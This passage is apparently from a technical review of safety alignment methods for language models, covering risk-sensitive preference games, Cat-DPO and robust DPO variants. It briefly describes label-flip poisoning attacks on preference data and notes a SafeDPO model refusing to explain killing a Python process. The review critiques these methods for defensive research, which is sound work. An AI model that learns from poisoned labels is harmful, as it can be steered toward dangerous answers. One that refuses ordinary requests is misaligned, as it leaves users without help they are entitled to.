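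The "risk" here is that an answer will lose badly to other answers the same model might have given to the same prompt. Harm affects the score only through the judge's preference, so, as with Ra-DPO, the risk measure is not applied to a measure of harm. B would get the same score whether it lost to two opponents because it was dangerous and they were refusals, or because it was dull and they were unusually helpful.

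The same framework allows risk measures over prompts, annotators or levels of harm. The researchers trained two further models using levels of harm. One used fixed weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8 for safe, mildly unsafe, moderately unsafe and severely unsafe training data, and the other applied CVaR across these four groups. Both emphasize severe harm more than the opponent-based method does, but they did somewhat worse in the tests.

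With ordinary averages, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a single model can represent both players. CVaR and entropic risk break this symmetry in the final payoffs, which could have made the game much harder to solve. The researchers prove that one model is still enough, because adding a constant to every payoff changes either measure by the same constant, and adding a constant to every answer's score does not affect which answers the model favours. Their guarantee of fast convergence holds only if the distortion from the risk measure is small compared with β.

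### The judge, the opponents and the four test groups

According to the appendix, the base model is Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, fine-tuned on Alpaca instructions, though the main text cites the Llama 2 paper, apparently by mistake. The researchers trained small sets of added weights on prompts and preferences from PKU-SafeRLHF. They trained every game method for ten epochs with the same learning rate and batch size.

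PairJudge, a classifier trained on a mixture of preferences like those in Anthropic HH and safety labels from PKU-SafeRLHF, was the judge in training and also scored preference in the tests. Any of its quirks that the models learned to exploit would therefore raise their preference scores. The safety scores are more independent because they come from a Beaver cost model that was not used in training.

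Each model wrote four answers per prompt, and the researchers compared these with answers from eight opponents. Five opponents were the starting model at different temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words). At the highest temperature, its output was close to nonsense. The other three opponents were small chat models from outside the experiment. An answer won only if PairJudge preferred it to the opponent's answer and the cost model gave it a lower cost.

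The test prompts, which the researchers kept out of training, formed four groups:

- **Random:** 100 prompts drawn without regard to type
- **Conflict:** 100 prompts for which the preference label and the safety label disagree
- **Severe:** 100 prompts with unsafe answers at the highest severity level
- **Mild:** 136 prompts with unsafe answers at the lowest severity level

CVaR at 25% is a model's average win rate on the quarter of prompts where it wins least often. A low win rate does not necessarily mean the answers are harmful, because an answer with a cost of −8 loses to one with a cost of −10 even though both are safe. The scores measure how consistently a model beats these eight opponents, so they are at best indirect evidence of how harmful its worst responses are.

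### Results in the tail

The researchers give exact figures for the worst eighth of prompts. "Neutral" means training with the ordinary average. EGPO is a game method that takes a trial step, then computes the real update from the resulting model. Nash-MD is another game method, in which the opponent is a blend of the current and reference models.

| Model | Random | Conflict | Severe | Mild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
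| Starting model | 2.5% | 2.4% | 1.9% | 2.4% |
| EGPO, published model | 4.8% | 4.8% | 11.0% | 9.1% |
| EGPO, retrained, neutral | 27.9% | 32.4% | 54.9% | 41.2% |
| Nash-MD, neutral | 22.9% | 28.0% | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| IPO, neutral | 27.1% | 33.8% | 57.2% | 50.8% |
| IPO, entropic, τ = 5 | 30.8% | 37.1% | 54.8% | 48.8% |
| IPO, entropic, τ = 10 | 37.1% | 40.3% | 60.9% | 53.6% |
| EGPO, entropic, τ = 5 | 36.8% | 34.1% | 57.2% | 44.5% |
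| IPO, CVaR, worst 25% | 36.8% | 37.2% | 56.5% | 49.4% |
| IPO, CVaR, worst 12.5% | 30.8% | 34.2% | 56.8% | 48.6% |

On random prompts, all five risk-sensitive models beat neutral IPO by 4 to 10 points. On the severe and mild groups, whose prompts were chosen for unsafe answers, only the entropic model with τ = 10 beats it, and the other four are level with it or slightly worse. EGPO with entropic risk beats its neutral version in all four groups, by about 2 to 9 points.

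For the worst quarter, the researchers give each model's change from neutral IPO, in percentage points:

| Model | Random | Conflict | Severe | Mild | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO, entropic, τ = 5 | +2.1 | +3.4 | −1.0 | −1.7 | +0.7 |
| IPO, entropic, τ = 10 | +6.6 | +6.4 | +3.7 | +3.1 | +5.0 |
| EGPO, entropic, τ = 5 | +6.3 | −1.5 | +0.5 | −4.7 | +0.2 |
| IPO, CVaR, worst 25% | +6.3 | +1.7 | +0.4 | −0.3 | +2.0 |
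| IPO, CVaR, worst 12.5% | +2.2 | +0.8 | −0.4 | −1.6 | +0.3 |

The results don't support the caption's claims that improvement is consistent and largest on the conflict group. Seven of the twenty changes are negative. The average gain over the five models is 4.7 points on random prompts and 2.2 on conflict prompts, and only the entropic model with τ = 5 had its largest gain on the conflict group. These results do not establish that risk-sensitive training helps most where preference and safety disagree, though the idea is plausible.

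The case for the method therefore depends mostly on one model, the entropic one with τ = 10. It improved in every group, but it is the best of five reported settings, and the researchers also trained models with other values of τ and α. Chance could also affect the results, since the worst eighth of 100 prompts is only twelve or thirteen. The published margins of error for the trained models range from about 5 to 12 points. On random prompts, the worst-eighth scores are 37.1 ± 9.5 for the entropic model and 27.1 ± 12.3 for neutral IPO. Both models answered the same prompts, so the difference is probably more certain than the overlapping ranges suggest, but the researchers give no margin of error for it.

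### Did the average improve too?

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) write in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that methods for making bad outputs rarer typically lower average performance. The developers of the preference game report no such drop and call the result "robustness without a performance tax". If the average rose, however, part of the gain on the worst responses may come from a general improvement in the model.

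The researchers plot the average win rates without printing the numbers, but two other published figures are enough to estimate the change. One is the robustness ratio, which is CVaR at 25% divided by the mean. For random prompts it is 55.6% for neutral IPO and 61.9% for the entropic model with τ = 10. The other is the 6.6-point gain in CVaR. If C is neutral IPO's CVaR, the change in the mean is

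$$\frac{C + 6.6}{0.619} - \frac{C}{0.556}$$

C must be at least 27.1, the average over the worst eighth, because the worst quarter also includes easier prompts. It cannot be much above 48, because the other three quarters of prompts would then need an average win rate above 100%. Within these limits the mean rose by about 2 to 6 points. The same calculation works for the other groups:

| Group | Ratio, neutral IPO | Ratio, entropic τ = 10 | Change in CVaR, worst 25% | Implied change in mean |
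|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 55.6% | 61.9% | +6.6 | +2 to +6 |
| Conflict | 58.9% | 64.4% | +6.4 | +2 to +5 |
| Severe | 75.7% | 78.4% | +3.7 | about +2 |
| Mild | 72.0% | 74.2% | +3.1 | about +2 |

The mean improved in every group. If scores for the worst quarter had risen only in proportion to the mean, that would account for at most about half of each CVaR gain. The rest comes from a smaller gap between typical and difficult prompts.

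### One opponent against eight

Neutral IPO and the risk-sensitive IPO models differ in sample size as well as objective. Neutral IPO, labeled "k = 1" in these tables, sampled one opposing answer at a time. The risk-sensitive models sampled eight, since a risk measure requires several. Eight answers give a much less noisy estimate of an ordinary average than one does, so some of the improvement could come from the larger sample.

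The researchers also trained neutral models with eight opponents and compared them with the risk-sensitive models in the appendix. On random prompts, the two kinds of model had "largely indistinguishable" distributions of win rates, which suggests that much of the 6.6-point gain on those prompts comes from using more opponents. The risk-sensitive models did better on the conflict group and had their clearest lead on the severe group, as one would hope for a safety method. The entropic model with τ = 10 again did best, with the highest CVaR at 25% in three of the four groups. The comparison with eight opponents is fairer, but its results are mostly in plots, so the size of the lead is hard to state.

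The fairer comparison also casts some doubt on the claim that the risk-sensitive models gained robustness without losing average performance. According to the main text, they matched or exceeded neutral IPO against every opponent on random prompts. But according to the appendix, the neutral models with eight opponents and the model with fixed severity weights had the highest average win rates on safety and on the combined measure. These statements are hard to reconcile, though the differences may be small.

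The neutral baselines were not tuned. The risk-sensitive IPO models drifted slightly further from the reference model, and the researchers report no neutral run with a lower β to match that drift. They also report no test for over-refusal. The risk-sensitive models gave more consistent answers to repeated prompts, which could mean that they reliably respond well or that they repeat the same cautious reply.

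### What the results imply about DPO

Neutral IPO is the method in the experiment closest to standard DPO, but the two learn from different data. DPO uses a fixed set of pairs labelled by annotators, while the game methods use answers that the model writes during training and that PairJudge scores. IPO also has a squared loss and an opponent that changes as the model improves. The researchers show that DPO corresponds to a game in which the opponent stays frozen as the reference model, and they derive a risk-sensitive version of DPO, but they did not train a model with either method.

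These tables therefore don't show that any of the models beats DPO. A DPO model might have scored below neutral IPO, because it isn't trained on its own mistakes, or above it, because human labels may be more accurate than PairJudge. Such differences in training can have larger effects than any risk measure had in this experiment. The published EGPO model and the retrained neutral one use the same algorithm, but the retrained model scores 23 points higher on the worst eighth of random prompts and 44 points higher on the severe group.

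The results support the narrower conclusion that a strongly risk-averse score seems to help on difficult prompts when the judge is fixed and several opponents are sampled. This is a reason to test risk-sensitive DPO on the same pairs, using a cost model to measure the worst answers directly.

### Reinforcement learning on the harm distribution

Reinforcement-learning studies have measured harm in the worst answers more directly. Risk-averse RLHF (RA-RLHF), a method from 2024, samples answers during training and updates the model on those with the lowest rewards. Its risk measure applies to the possible answers to each prompt, so if the reward is a harm score, the measure focuses on the most harmful answers. Liu, Wu and colleagues reran RA-RLHF on safety prompts in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), using Pythia-70M, a very small model. They scored harmlessness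 as the negative of a Beaver model's cost, so higher is safer.

| Share of answers used in training | Average over the worst 20% | Average over the worst 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |

Training on the worst 10% instead of the worst 90% raised the tail score by 2.9 points but the score over most of the distribution by only 0.4. The standard deviations across five random seeds were about 0.2, so the tail difference is much too large to be noise. These results give clearer evidence than the preference game that a risk-averse objective can mainly affect the tail.

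RA-RLHF needs a separate model for every level of caution. Liu and colleagues' new method, risk-conditioned fine-tuning, takes the level as an input, so a user can change it without retraining. Its single model scored 8.54 over the worst 20%, almost the same as the 8.58 of an RA-RLHF model trained for that level. The safety task rewarded only low harm, so these scores don't measure helpfulness.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares whole distributions of cost, using a method called Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD). The method is based on stochastic dominance. One model dominates another in safety if its cost is no higher at any point in the ranking from the safest answer to the most harmful. For example, its median, 90th percentile and 99th percentile costs must all be at least as low. RAD enforces this only partly. It adds up the improvements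 over the starting model at the points where cost fell and requires the total to reach a set amount, so cost may still rise at other points. A developer can give more weight to the most harmful answers, and one choice of weights corresponds to CVaR.

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on BeaverTails, with Safe RLHF as the main comparison. The CVaR version of RAD gave safe answers 97% of the time, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 55% for the starting model. Its cost was lower than Safe RLHF's in the tail but higher on average, and a reward model less often rated its answers as more helpful. The 97% is less definite than it seems, because the paper describes the cost model as trained with the standard Bradley–Terry objective, which on its own does not make a cost of zero the boundary between safe and unsafe. On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, GPT-4o-mini judged the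 CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF on 28.6% of prompts and more harmful on 24.9%, with ties on the rest, but this gap was smaller than the variation between seeds.

None of these results includes a DPO model. Safe RLHF was safer than DPO-HARMLESS in the experiment by Kim and colleagues and less often safe than RAD here, but this does not show that RAD is safer than DPO, because the two experiments used different base models, training data and cost models. Even if RAD or RA-RLHF beat DPO directly, the risk measure might not be the reason, since reinforcement learning also lets a model learn from its own new answers and standard DPO does not. Separating these two effects would require a comparison with a risk-neutral version of the same method.

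## Cat-DPO: harm measured category by category

CVaR selects the worst results regardless of subject. Harm can also concentrate in certain subjects, such as drugs or cybercrime, and an average over all test prompts can hide this. Yang, Nian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cat-DPO* that most preference-based safety methods reduce safety to a single number and apply it the same way to every pair. The resulting model, they say, looks safe on average but stays relatively unsafe in a minority of harm categories. Their version of DPO gives each category its own safety margin and adjusts it during training.

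### An average over unequal categories

In this invented example, two models answer the same 1,000 prompts. The table shows how many of their answers are unsafe.

| Category | Prompts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 400 | 8 (2%) | 20 (5%) |
| Cybercrime | 300 | 6 (2%) | 15 (5%) |
| Drugs | 240 | 6 (2.5%) | 12 (5%) |
| Animal abuse | 60 | 24 (40%) | 6 (10%) |
| All prompts | 1,000 | 44 (4.4%) | 53 (5.3%) |

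Model A has a higher harmless ratio than Model B, 95.6% against 94.7%, although it fails on 40% of prompts about animal abuse. Those prompts make up only 6% of the test, so the failures add just 2.4 points to A's overall failure rate. If every category counted equally, the average failure rate would be 11.6% for A and 6.3% for B. Researchers can therefore expose this kind of problem by reporting the categories separately, without any new training method.

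Small categories are also at a disadvantage in training, because a category with 6% of the pairs supplies only about 6% of the training signal. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that some of the nineteen harm categories in PKU-SafeRLHF have too few examples.

### One limit and one margin for each category

C-DPO, SACPO and CAN set a single limit on average harm. Yang and colleagues treat safety as a problem with a separate constraint for each category. In simplified notation, the developer maximizes reward minus the usual penalty for drift, subject to

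$$P(\text{unsafe answer} \mid \text{category } k) \le C_k \qquad \text{for every category } k$$

Each limit then needs its own multiplier λ_k, the price of an unsafe answer in that category. Let h be 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one, so that the combined reward is r − λ_k h. As in ordinary DPO, the ideal model's log-ratios reveal this combined reward. If u is again the quantity inside σ in standard DPO, the difference in ordinary reward is u − λ_k(h_l − h_w). Putting this into the Bradley–Terry formula gives

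$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(u - \lambda_k (h_l - h_w)\big)\big]$$

This is the DPO loss with a safety margin of λ_k. A margin can therefore follow directly from a limit on harm, whereas *BSO* calls SafeDPO's fixed margin a heuristic.

Cat-DPO tightens a category's margin while the model still produces unsafe responses there and relaxes it once the model has caught up. A simple rule with this behaviour, similar to the one C-DPO uses for its single multiplier, is

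$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(p_k - C_k)\big)$$

where p_k is the current share of unsafe answers in category k and η sets the size of the step. Suppose the limit is 5% in both of two categories, η is 10 and both margins start at 2. The table follows a pair with one safe and one unsafe answer, where the model already has a lead of u = 4 for the safe one.

| | Cybercrime | Violence |
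|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers now | 30% | 3% |
| New margin | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Weight of the pair in the next update | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Weight with a fixed margin of 10 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

With the adaptive margins, training continues on cybercrime and nearly stops on violence, whereas the fixed margin pushes equally hard on both. A fixed margin eventually gives less weight to pairs that the model ranks correctly by a wide gap. But this adjustment depends only on the training pairs, and a model can rank those correctly while still writing unsafe answers of its own.

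Adjusting the margins this way requires estimating how often the model fails in each category, and these estimates are noisy. C-DPO generated 4,000 answers per round to estimate one average. Splitting them equally among nineteen categories would leave about 210 per category, and the estimate of a true 5% failure rate would then have a standard error of 1.5 percentage points.

Assigning answers to categories also introduces errors. An answer that explains phishing might count as cybercrime, a privacy violation and economic crime, so the algorithm needs a rule for choosing or combining margins. Ji and colleagues found that their annotators sometimes disagreed about categories. Their moderation model, a classifier trained on the labels, was 93% accurate at separating safe from unsafe answers but identified the exact set of categories only 71.3% of the time.

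The idea of protecting the worst-off group predates Cat-DPO. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) introduced a version of DPO that adds group information to the prompt and minimizes the loss of the group with the highest loss. In experiments, the method improved results for the worst-performing groups and reduced the imbalance between groups. It targets how well the model fits each group's preferences rather than how often the model gives harmful answers. Inconsistent labels can also cause a high loss, so a method that always concentrates on the worst group may keep working on a group it cannot improve. A limit on harm avoids this problem if the model can meet it, because the pressure to reduce harm eases once the limit is met.

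### Results on two models

Yang and colleagues compared Cat-DPO with six preference-learning baselines on two language models. They report that it improved overall helpfulness and harmlessness, and reduced the variance in safety across categories and the gap between the best and worst categories. Their abstract does not give the size of these effects.

All of these safety measures can improve while the worst category stays the same. Suppose three equally large categories have unsafe rates of 2%, 20% and 30%, and a new training method changes them to 5%, 8% and 30%. The average falls from 17.3% to 14.3%, the gap between the best and worst categories shrinks from 28 points to 25, and the variance falls from 201 to 186 squared points. But the worst category is as unsafe as before, and the best category's unsafe rate has more than doubled. The unsafe rate in the worst category is therefore more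 informative than the gap or the variance.

Lowering average harm can also shrink the gap between the best and worst categories. If a method halves the unsafe rate in every category, a category at 4% falls to 2% and one at 40% falls to 20%. The gap between them shrinks from 36 points to 18, but the worst category is still ten times as unsafe as the best. To show that separate margins make harm rates more equal across categories, an experiment has to compare models with similar average harm.

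The reported gain in overall helpfulness is evidence against the simplest explanation, that the model became safer by refusing everything. It doesn't rule out over-refusal in particular categories. A tight margin on cybercrime might teach a model to refuse ordinary programming questions, much as the SafeDPO model refused to explain how to kill a Python process, while relaxed margins elsewhere make it more helpful. An average over all requests could hide this, just as it can hide harm concentrated in particular categories. Detecting it would take a test like XSTest for each category.

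### How large a gap can arise by chance

Splitting a test into categories leaves fewer prompts in each, and chance alone then makes some categories look worse than others. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, study this problem for classifiers that serve different groups of people. If Y_k is the measured rate in group k, μ_k the true rate, σ_k the standard error and K the number of groups, then on average

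$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y)\big] = \mathrm{Var}(\mu) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \sigma_k^2$$

The measured variance exceeds the true variance by the average squared standard error. In simulations, Lum and colleagues found that chance also inflated the gap between the best and worst groups, and inflated it more when they divided the same number of people into more groups.

The 798 answers per model in the SafeDPO test would provide about 40 for each of nineteen categories. If a model's true unsafe rate were 5% in every category, the worst category would typically show a rate of about 12% and the best about zero. If the true rate were 20% in every category, the gap between the worst and best measured rates would typically be about 23 points. A method that lowered harm from 20% to 5% in every category would therefore seem to halve the gap between categories, even though the true rates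 were equal across categories both before and after.

Comparing models on the baseline's worst category can also show an improvement where there is none. In the example with a true rate of 5% in every category, the baseline's worst category measured 12% only by chance. A second model with the same true rates would average 5% on that category if its errors were independent of the baseline's, so it would appear to be 7 points better. Researchers can avoid this by using half the prompts to identify the worst category and the other half to compare the models on it.

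Lum and colleagues propose subtracting the average squared standard error from the measured variance. Error bars from bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test data, need an additional correction. In simulations with 100 groups that all had the same true accuracy, the ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance never contained the true value of zero, but with the additional correction they contained it more than 99% of the time. On real data, a model that predicted people's incomes seemed to differ clearly between racial and age groups in the share of high earners it identified, but after the correction these differences were no longer distinguishable from zero.

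Large differences pass such checks. In the first example, the drop from 40% to 10% on animal abuse is about four standard errors, even with 60 prompts. A drop from 20% to 10% would be about one and a half standard errors. An experiment would need about 200 prompts per category, or 3,800 for nineteen categories, to have an 80% chance of detecting that smaller drop. These figures account for variation from the choice of prompts, but not for variation between training runs.

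### Separating the categories from the margin

The comparison is broad, covering two models and six baselines, but its strength depends on how carefully the baselines were tuned. In the SafeDPO experiments, a single fixed margin made DPO-HARMLESS much safer, so if Cat-DPO beats plain DPO, the gain could come from having any margin rather than a separate one for each category.

A DPO model with a single adaptive margin would be a more informative baseline. If it used the same pairs, safe/unsafe marks and feedback from the model's own answers, it would differ from Cat-DPO only in that all categories would share a margin. A model with a single fixed margin, tuned as carefully as Cat-DPO's settings, would show whether adapting the margin helps. Another useful baseline would be standard DPO with extra copies of the pairs from weak categories, which might help if those categories are unsafe mainly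 because they are rare in the data.

### Why the worst category may not contain the worst answers

A category's unsafe rate, like the harmless ratio, does not measure how harmful the unsafe answers are. Under the PKU severity levels, swearing at someone is a minor insult, while releasing a virus that causes a pandemic is a severe threat to public health. Copyright violations have no severe level, so a model could have its highest unsafe rate in copyright without giving any severe answers there.

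Suppose a model answers 100 prompts about insults and 100 about public health. It gives 20 unsafe answers on insults, each with a cost of 2, and two on public health, each with a cost of 30. All its other answers have a cost of −5. Insults are the worst category by both unsafe rate (20% against 2%) and average cost (−3.6 against −4.3). But the worst 1% of all answers consists of the two unsafe answers on public health, so CVaR for that share is 30. Halving the number of unsafe answers on insults would cut the worst category's unsafe rate to 10% and leave that CVaR unchanged.

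With the same 5% limit for both categories, the margin rule above would tighten the margin on insults and relax it on public health, where the more dangerous answers are. A developer could set stricter limits for categories with potentially catastrophic harm, but checking a limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000 prompts, all from the category being checked.

Measuring severity directly requires a judge that can detect it. Ji and colleagues' moderation model, trained to label severity, was 85% accurate overall but identified only 64% of the severe cases, which matter most for tail harm. Of the cases it labelled severe, 71% were correct.

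## Robust DPO: training on mislabelled or shifted preferences

SafeDPO and Cat-DPO train more strongly on pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, so a wrong label does more damage. Robust versions of DPO try to limit the damage from wrong labels, or from a difference between the preferences in the training data and those of the model's eventual users.

Preference labels can be wrong for several reasons. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random mistakes, where every label is equally likely to be reversed, from ambiguity, where a reversal is more likely when the two answers are close in quality. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) considers an attacker who steers the model by reversing selected labels, without adding data. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) finds substantial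 label noise in Anthropic HH and reports that removing the suspected errors improved the results of several training methods.

### What one flipped pair does

Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's bank account, and an annotator mistakenly marks an answer that gives instructions as preferred over one that refuses. The model has already learned from similar pairs to favour the refusal by 4, measured in u, the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss.

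On a correctly labelled pair with this lead, the model already strongly prefers the labelled answer, so the pair's weight in the DPO update is only σ(−4) = 0.018. On the flipped pair, the label contradicts the model's strong preference, so the weight is σ(4) = 0.982. It pushes the model towards the harmful answer about 55 times as hard as a correct pair pushes it towards the safe one. If one pair in ten is flipped and the model cannot distinguish the flipped pairs, the next update reduces its lead for safe answers. The lead settles where the opposing pushes balance, at log((1 − ε)/ε) for a flip rate ε. This is 2.2 at 10% flips and 0.4 at 40%, whereas with correct labels the lead would keep growing.

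Three older losses respond to this problem in different ways. Write ℓ(u) for the DPO loss on one pair, −log σ(u). Conservative DPO (cDPO) treats every label as slightly uncertain and mixes in some loss for the opposite label. Robust DPO (rDPO), which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan introduced in *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), subtracts that loss instead:

$$\ell_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\epsilon)\,\ell(u) + \epsilon\,\ell(-u), \qquad \ell_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\ell(u) - \epsilon\,\ell(-u)}{1-2\epsilon}$$

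Distributionally Robustifying DPO (Dr. DPO), from Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, keeps the labels but changes how much each pair counts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dr. DPO}} = -\beta' \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\ell(u)/\beta'}\big]$$

In this loss, a pair's share of the update is proportional to σ(u)^{1/β′}, so pairs that the model ranks against their label contribute less, especially when β′ is small. The table shows the result of applying each loss to nine correct pairs and one flipped pair, all with a lead of 4 for the safe answer, using ε = 0.1 and β′ = 1. Positive numbers mean that the update moves the model towards the safe answer.

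| Loss | Each correct pair | The flipped pair | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.018 | −0.982 | −0.82 |
| cDPO | −0.082 | −0.882 | −1.62 |
| rDPO | +0.143 | −1.107 | +0.18 |
| Dr. DPO | +0.020 | −0.020 | +0.16 |

Only Dr. DPO really limits the push from the flipped pair. rDPO makes that push slightly stronger, but it strengthens the correct pairs so much that the total equals what DPO would get from ten correct labels. This requires the developer to know the flip rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that 5% to 20% covers most real annotation noise, and at 50% the formula breaks down because the labels carry no information. cDPO does worse than DPO in this example because it also pulls correct pairs back once the lead passes 2.2. Its aim is to prevent overconfidence, not to restore the lead that clean labels would have produced.

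### CompassDPO

A newer method, *CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), tries to correct only the pairs that look suspicious, using the model's own margin between the two answers as a "compass". If the model has come to favour the refusal over the instructions in similar pairs, a label that favours the instructions conflicts with the direction of training so far.

CompassDPO's first control adjusts the direction of the update for pairs that conflict with the compass, by mixing the loss for the given label with the loss for the reversed one. This resembles cDPO, but CompassDPO mixes the losses for only a few pairs, within a fixed budget, and starts after a warm-up because the compass is of little use before the model has learned anything. If the reversed label received half the weight in the bank-account example, the flipped pair's push would fall from 0.98 to 0.48, while the nine correct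 pairs would keep their ordinary DPO weights.

The second control limits the size of the update. In statistics, winsorizing replaces extreme values with less extreme ones, and CompassDPO applies a soft version to the pairs with the highest losses. For example, if the threshold were 2 and only a fifth of the loss above it counted, the flipped pair's loss would fall from 4.02 to 2.40 and its push would drop to 0.20, close to the combined push of 0.16 from the nine correct pairs. CompassDPO adapts the threshold during training. An earlier version of the paper, from March 2026, called the whole method wDPO, after this step.

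Liu and colleagues tested CompassDPO on PKU-SafeRLHF with four base models and on several safety benchmarks from outside the training data. They report consistent improvements over DPO and its robust variants, especially with artificially flipped labels. In its best listed results, CompassDPO had a 90.23% win rate on the PKU-SafeRLHF-30K test, and MD-Judge, a safety classifier, marked 1.64% of its answers as unsafe on Anthropic HH, 1.04% on SaladBench and 0.21% on Do-Not-Answer. A second Do-Not-Answer figure (6.82%) and the HarmBench figure (21.5%) are much higher, presumably because they come from a weaker base model. These experiments did measure harm, but only as the frequency of unsafe answers.

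### Unsafe answers with unflipped labels

Several of the same researchers give comparable figures for DPO and the older robust losses in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026). They also trained four base models on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. Their method, ShaPO, trains the model to stay safe under small harmful changes to the weights of the 1% of neurons most closely associated with safety. ShaPO-T, the version in the table, needs no reward model.

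In each cell, the first number is the unsafe rate on the PKU test, measured with MD-Judge. The second is the average unsafe rate on Do-Not-Answer, HarmBench, SaladBench and Anthropic HH, measured with MD-Judge and an Nvidia safety classifier. These results are from training without flipped labels.

| Method | Pythia-2.8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 57.1%; 41.2% | 11.3%; 8.6% | 26.6%; 22.9% | 20.6%; 14.4% |
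| cDPO | 60.3%; 41.9% | 25.4%; 19.1% | 37.9%; 30.7% | 31.8%; 21.3% |
| rDPO | 57.8%; 39.7% | 4.1%; 3.3% | 6.6%; 4.0% | 4.5%; 3.2% |
| Dr. DPO | 30.0%; 23.9% | 2.4%; 1.2% | 4.4%; 2.1% | 2.0%; 1.1% |
| ShaPO-T | 15.2%; 7.7% | 1.3%; 0.6% | 2.8%; 1.4% | 0.8%; 0.4% |

At least some methods keep their gains without artificial noise. On Qwen2.5-7B, the percentages are consistent with 164 unsafe answers out of 798 for DPO and 16 for Dr. DPO. The advantage also holds on the four outside benchmarks. However, cDPO is less safe than DPO on every base model, and rDPO hardly differs from DPO on Pythia.

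It is less clear whether the gains come from better handling of bad labels. "Clean" data here is only unflipped, so Dr. DPO may be discounting real annotation errors in it. A simpler explanation for rDPO is that its gradient weight on a correctly ranked pair never drops below ε/(1 − 2ε), or 0.125 at ε = 0.1, however large the preferred answer's lead becomes. rDPO therefore keeps widening the gap between safe and harmful answers after DPO has nearly stopped, much as SafeDPO's margin does. cDPO's loss is lowest at a limited lead, so it stops widening the gap early. On the three newer base models, the order from least to most safe is cDPO, DPO, rDPO, as one would expect if continuing to widen the gap mattered more than handling label noise.

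Yang and colleagues used β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for every method, and the recommended β′ = 1 for Dr. DPO, so the DPO baseline was again untuned. They also report no test for over-refusal, so the lowest rates in the table are not evidence of usefulness.

For Qwen2.5-7B, Yang and colleagues report win rates of 75.8% for DPO and 88.9% for Dr. DPO, with GPT-4.1-mini comparing each model's answers with the preferred ones in the dataset. If CompassDPO's 90.2% comes from the same base model and settings, Dr. DPO had already achieved about nine tenths of CompassDPO's gain over DPO. Part of ShaPO's advantage over DPO comes from Dr. DPO. On Llama-3-8B, adding ShaPO's selective control to plain DPO left the PKU unsafe rate at 27.3%, compared with 26.6% without it. The version of ShaPO with a reward model has much lower unsafe rates in the main results, but it is built on Dr. DPO.

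### Label-flip experiments

Yang and colleagues then flipped up to 40% of the training labels for Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.2-3B. DPO's win rate fell sharply as the flip rate rose, the older robust losses slowed the decline, and ShaPO did best. They report only win rates for this test, which can fall because answers become less safe or because they become worse in other ways. The version of ShaPO with a reward model also used a Beaver cost model trained on unflipped PKU-SafeRLHF labels, an advantage the other methods lacked.

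*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) provides the most useful comparison of the losses. It measures win rates against a DPO model trained on unflipped labels, so a score of 50% would mean that the flips did no damage. DPO scored 45.9% at a flip rate of 10% and 34.5% at 30%. Averaged over the flip rates, DPO scored 40.7%, rDPO 45.3% and cDPO 36.8%, although both robust losses received the true flip rate. The three losses rank in the same order as in the ten-pair example, but rDPO recovered only about half of the win rate that DPO lost to the flips. The paper's own method, RW-DPO, beat the unflipped DPO model at every flip rate. Perfectly undoing the artificial flips would only have matched that model, so part of RW-DPO's gain must have another source.

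cDPO has done better elsewhere. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), cDPO and rDPO were both moderately resilient, and DPO was among the most sensitive methods. In those experiments reversals depended on the pair, while cDPO and rDPO assume one flip rate for all. *ROPO* (2024) reports a drop of at most 4% in win rate with 40% artificial noise, on datasets of general instructions and summaries. None of these figures is a measure of harm.

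The original experiments with rDPO and Dr. DPO on Anthropic HH did not establish that a robust loss reduces harm, because, as in the Ra-DPO experiments, a gain in accuracy on this dataset could come entirely from the helpfulness pairs. *Provably Robust DPO* reports that DPO deteriorated under heavy noise while rDPO held up better, both on HH and on a task of writing positive film reviews. For Dr. DPO, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on HH for one epoch, then ran one epoch of DPO or a competing method with β = 0.1 and 10% to 40% of the preferences randomly flipped. They found that Dr. DPO produced better text and higher preference accuracy, with and without the flips. Evidence that a robust loss reduces harm came later, from the PKU experiments.

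### When preferences change after training

A label can be correct for the people who supplied it and still be wrong for later users. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that preferences vary between regions, demographic groups and languages, and change as cultures do. Their two versions of DPO minimize the loss on the worst dataset within a set distance of the real one. Wasserstein DPO (WDPO) measures the distance by how far the examples themselves would have to move, and in practice penalizes losses that react strongly to small changes. KL DPO (KLDPO) measures it by KL divergence, so the worst dataset contains the same pairs with different weights:

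$$w_i \propto e^{\ell(u_i)/\tau}$$

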